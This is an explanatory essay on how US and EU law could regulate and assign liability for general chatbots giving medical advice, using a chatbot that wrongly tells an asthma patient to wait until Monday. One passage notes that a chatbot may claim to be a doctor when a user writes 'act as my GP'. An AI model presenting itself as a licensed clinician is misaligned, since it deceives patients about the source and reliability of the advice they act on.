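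The American Medical Association (AMA) also uses the word "licensure", but to mean permission for an AI system to perform a defined clinical function. Its policy, set out in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that an AI can't be licensed as a physician. The policy is partly a defence of the profession, but it also has a practical basis. The commentary explains that a board can examine a doctor, discipline them and ask them to explain a choice, whereas under the Cicero bill a company holds the licence and its software makes the decision.

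### Who regulates the practice of medicine?

In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts therefore question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Part of their objection has support in section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which keeps the act from limiting a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device within a legitimate practitioner–patient relationship.

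That provision protects practitioners, though, and current law doesn't treat software as a practitioner. An app sold to tell people with asthma whether they need urgent care is still a product, even if a nurse could do the same job. The objection would seem stronger if the FDA tried to license general chatbots through guidance, because it would then be regulating an activity without first showing that the product is a device.

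State licensing could also complicate the FDA's role. If a state declared a company to be a provider with its own patients, as the Cicero bill would, the company might argue that its chatbot's advice was medical practice and therefore outside the FDA's authority. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe medicines, avoids this conflict by requiring both state permission and FDA authorisation.

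Bergman and his co-authors propose a federal statute that would make federal certification of competence binding on the states but leave them in control of supervision and the scope of practice. Developers of clinical AI also want a single national licence because they think state-by-state approval slows innovation, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. Congress has not created such a licence.

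### Duties on general models in the EU

The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of the models' stated purpose. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. This would help the asthma company, which in the United States depends on whatever the developer chooses to share.

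Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial prompts, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Serious incidents include a death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI contributed only indirectly. If someone died after a chatbot told them to wait until Monday, the developer might have to report the death, without anyone having to prove that the chatbot was a medical device.

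The testing duty is less promising. A systemic risk has to affect the EU on a large scale. The code of practice that many developers have signed concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Under the code, developers should also look for other risks, including risks to public health. A fault that gave thousands of sick people wrong advice could qualify, but no rule requires developers to test their models on the same medical question worded in different ways.

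Enforcement has become simpler for chatbots like ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. According to Cuatrecasas, the 2026 amendments put such products under the Commission's AI Office alone, which can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. This arrangement excludes systems related to products such as medical devices, so if a health chatbot counted as a medical device, national authorities would take over supervising the product.

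If another company gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose, Article 25 makes that company the system's provider, with all a provider's duties once the high-risk rules start to apply. A start-up that sold a general chatbot as a triage service for emergency patients would become a provider in this way. Users who asked the same chatbot about asthma wouldn't change its purpose, even if there were millions of them. The original developer must normally help the new provider, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not become a high-risk one, much as a company can reduce its duties under the MDR by what it says about its product.

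### Misleading and unfair products

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without deciding whether a product is a medical device. Deception usually requires a claim or omission that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that advertised dependable health advice after testing only neatly written messages might face a similar accusation.

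The law on unfair practices fits wording sensitivity better than the law on deception does. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The person with asthma can't avoid the injury, because they don't know that leaving out the friend would have changed the answer. The developer would reply that its chatbot helps far more people than it harms, and the FTC would have to weigh that. The FTC's case would be stronger if the developer knew about the fault and could have fixed it cheaply.

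CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry has produced no public finding, and neither outlet reported that it covers medical advice. It could still uncover evidence companies don't have to share under device law, such as internal tests in which rewording a question changed the answer.

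### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

Several American states regulate how a chatbot presents itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans wording in an AI's advertising or operation that falsely implies its advice comes from a licensed human professional. Since 2025, Nevada has banned AI providers from claiming their systems can provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from conducting therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for support tasks.

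These laws can apply to one failure that depends on wording. A chatbot that normally calls itself an AI may claim to be a doctor when a user writes "act as my GP". California's law covers what the system does as well as how the company advertises it. But a chatbot can tell a user "you can wait until Monday" without breaking the law, because it isn't claiming to have a licence. The Nevada and Illinois rules don't cover asthma.

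Other proposals focus on supervision. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of legislation in all 50 states, found bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts that would require real-time professional supervision or continuous monitoring. It describes most state efforts as fragmented. A human supervisor might notice the danger behind a casual question, but no state has enough clinicians to supervise every health conversation with a general chatbot.

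Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and later another ban, but removed both from the bills before passing them (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026, *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*). An executive order against state AI laws followed. Bergman points out that an executive order can't override state law by itself, so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court blocks them.

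### Paying for the harm

Liability law applies after an injury, and in the EU it is about to become stricter. Member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

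A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Users will foreseeably repeat to a chatbot what their friends tell them, so this test could cover wording sensitivity whether or not the chatbot is a medical device. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as the conversation and its test results, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use. An older version of a chatbot stays under the old directive, but a substantial update may bring it under the new one.

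The biggest uncertainty is whether a chatbot's answer counts as part of the product. According to the new directive's preamble, information isn't a product. In *KRONE* (C-65/20, 2021), under the old directive, the EU Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice wasn't part of the physical newspaper.

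A chatbot company could argue that "wait until Monday" is the same kind of bad advice as a newspaper's. The better answer is probably that a chatbot's software, unlike a newspaper, produces the advice itself, and that a program which changes its advice because of an irrelevant remark has a fault in the way it works. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

An American judge drew a similar line in May 2025, in a lawsuit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI. She let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. In asthma cases, paired messages could help show a design fault. If the same facts produced "tonight" when the message didn't mention the friend and "Monday" when it did, the injured person could point to how the product behaves and not just to one bad sentence.

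Anyone who sued would still have to show that the advice made a difference. The company might reply that someone who asks only about Monday was already planning to wait. Many users would never suspect the chatbot, so they would never sue.

### Who should be responsible?

Vaidya reported comments to the FDA from provider groups that want developers to take responsibility for generative AI devices. The AMA's October 2026 liability brief would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they design, health systems for how they deploy it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA has an obvious interest in how responsibility is divided, and has separately asked the government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors (AMA comments on the White House's AI plans).

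It also has a good argument. American courts often apply the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. For generative AI, this concentrates liability on clinicians and shields developers from faults that clinicians can hardly detect, according to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*. The article proposes that a developer's share of liability should never fall as its system becomes more independent of meaningful human review. If *a* measures that independence and *L*(*a*) is the developer's share, then

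*a*₂ > *a*₁ implies *L*(*a*₂) ≥ *L*(*a*₁)

A review wouldn't count as meaningful if the doctor read only the AI's final recommendation and had no time to check it. A safe harbour would protect developers who met eight conditions.

Developers and their allies reply that different liability and licensing rules in every state would keep useful products from patients. The Cicero bill would cap some damages for companies in a trial scheme. They also say that the deployer controls how the product is used. Bergman partly agrees, citing a sepsis-prediction model from the software company Epic to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good performance in a particular hospital. Another reply is that the user is at fault. In its answer to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to misuse of ChatGPT.

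The second reply is reasonable when a hospital adds its own system prompt and documents to someone else's model. It doesn't help the developer of a general chatbot used at home, because that developer is also the deployer. The developer chooses the model, instructions and guardrails, and has the logs. Under the AMA's criteria, the developer would therefore bear nearly all the responsibility for the "Monday" reply. No physician took part in the conversation, and the person with asthma did nothing more unusual than mention what a friend had said.
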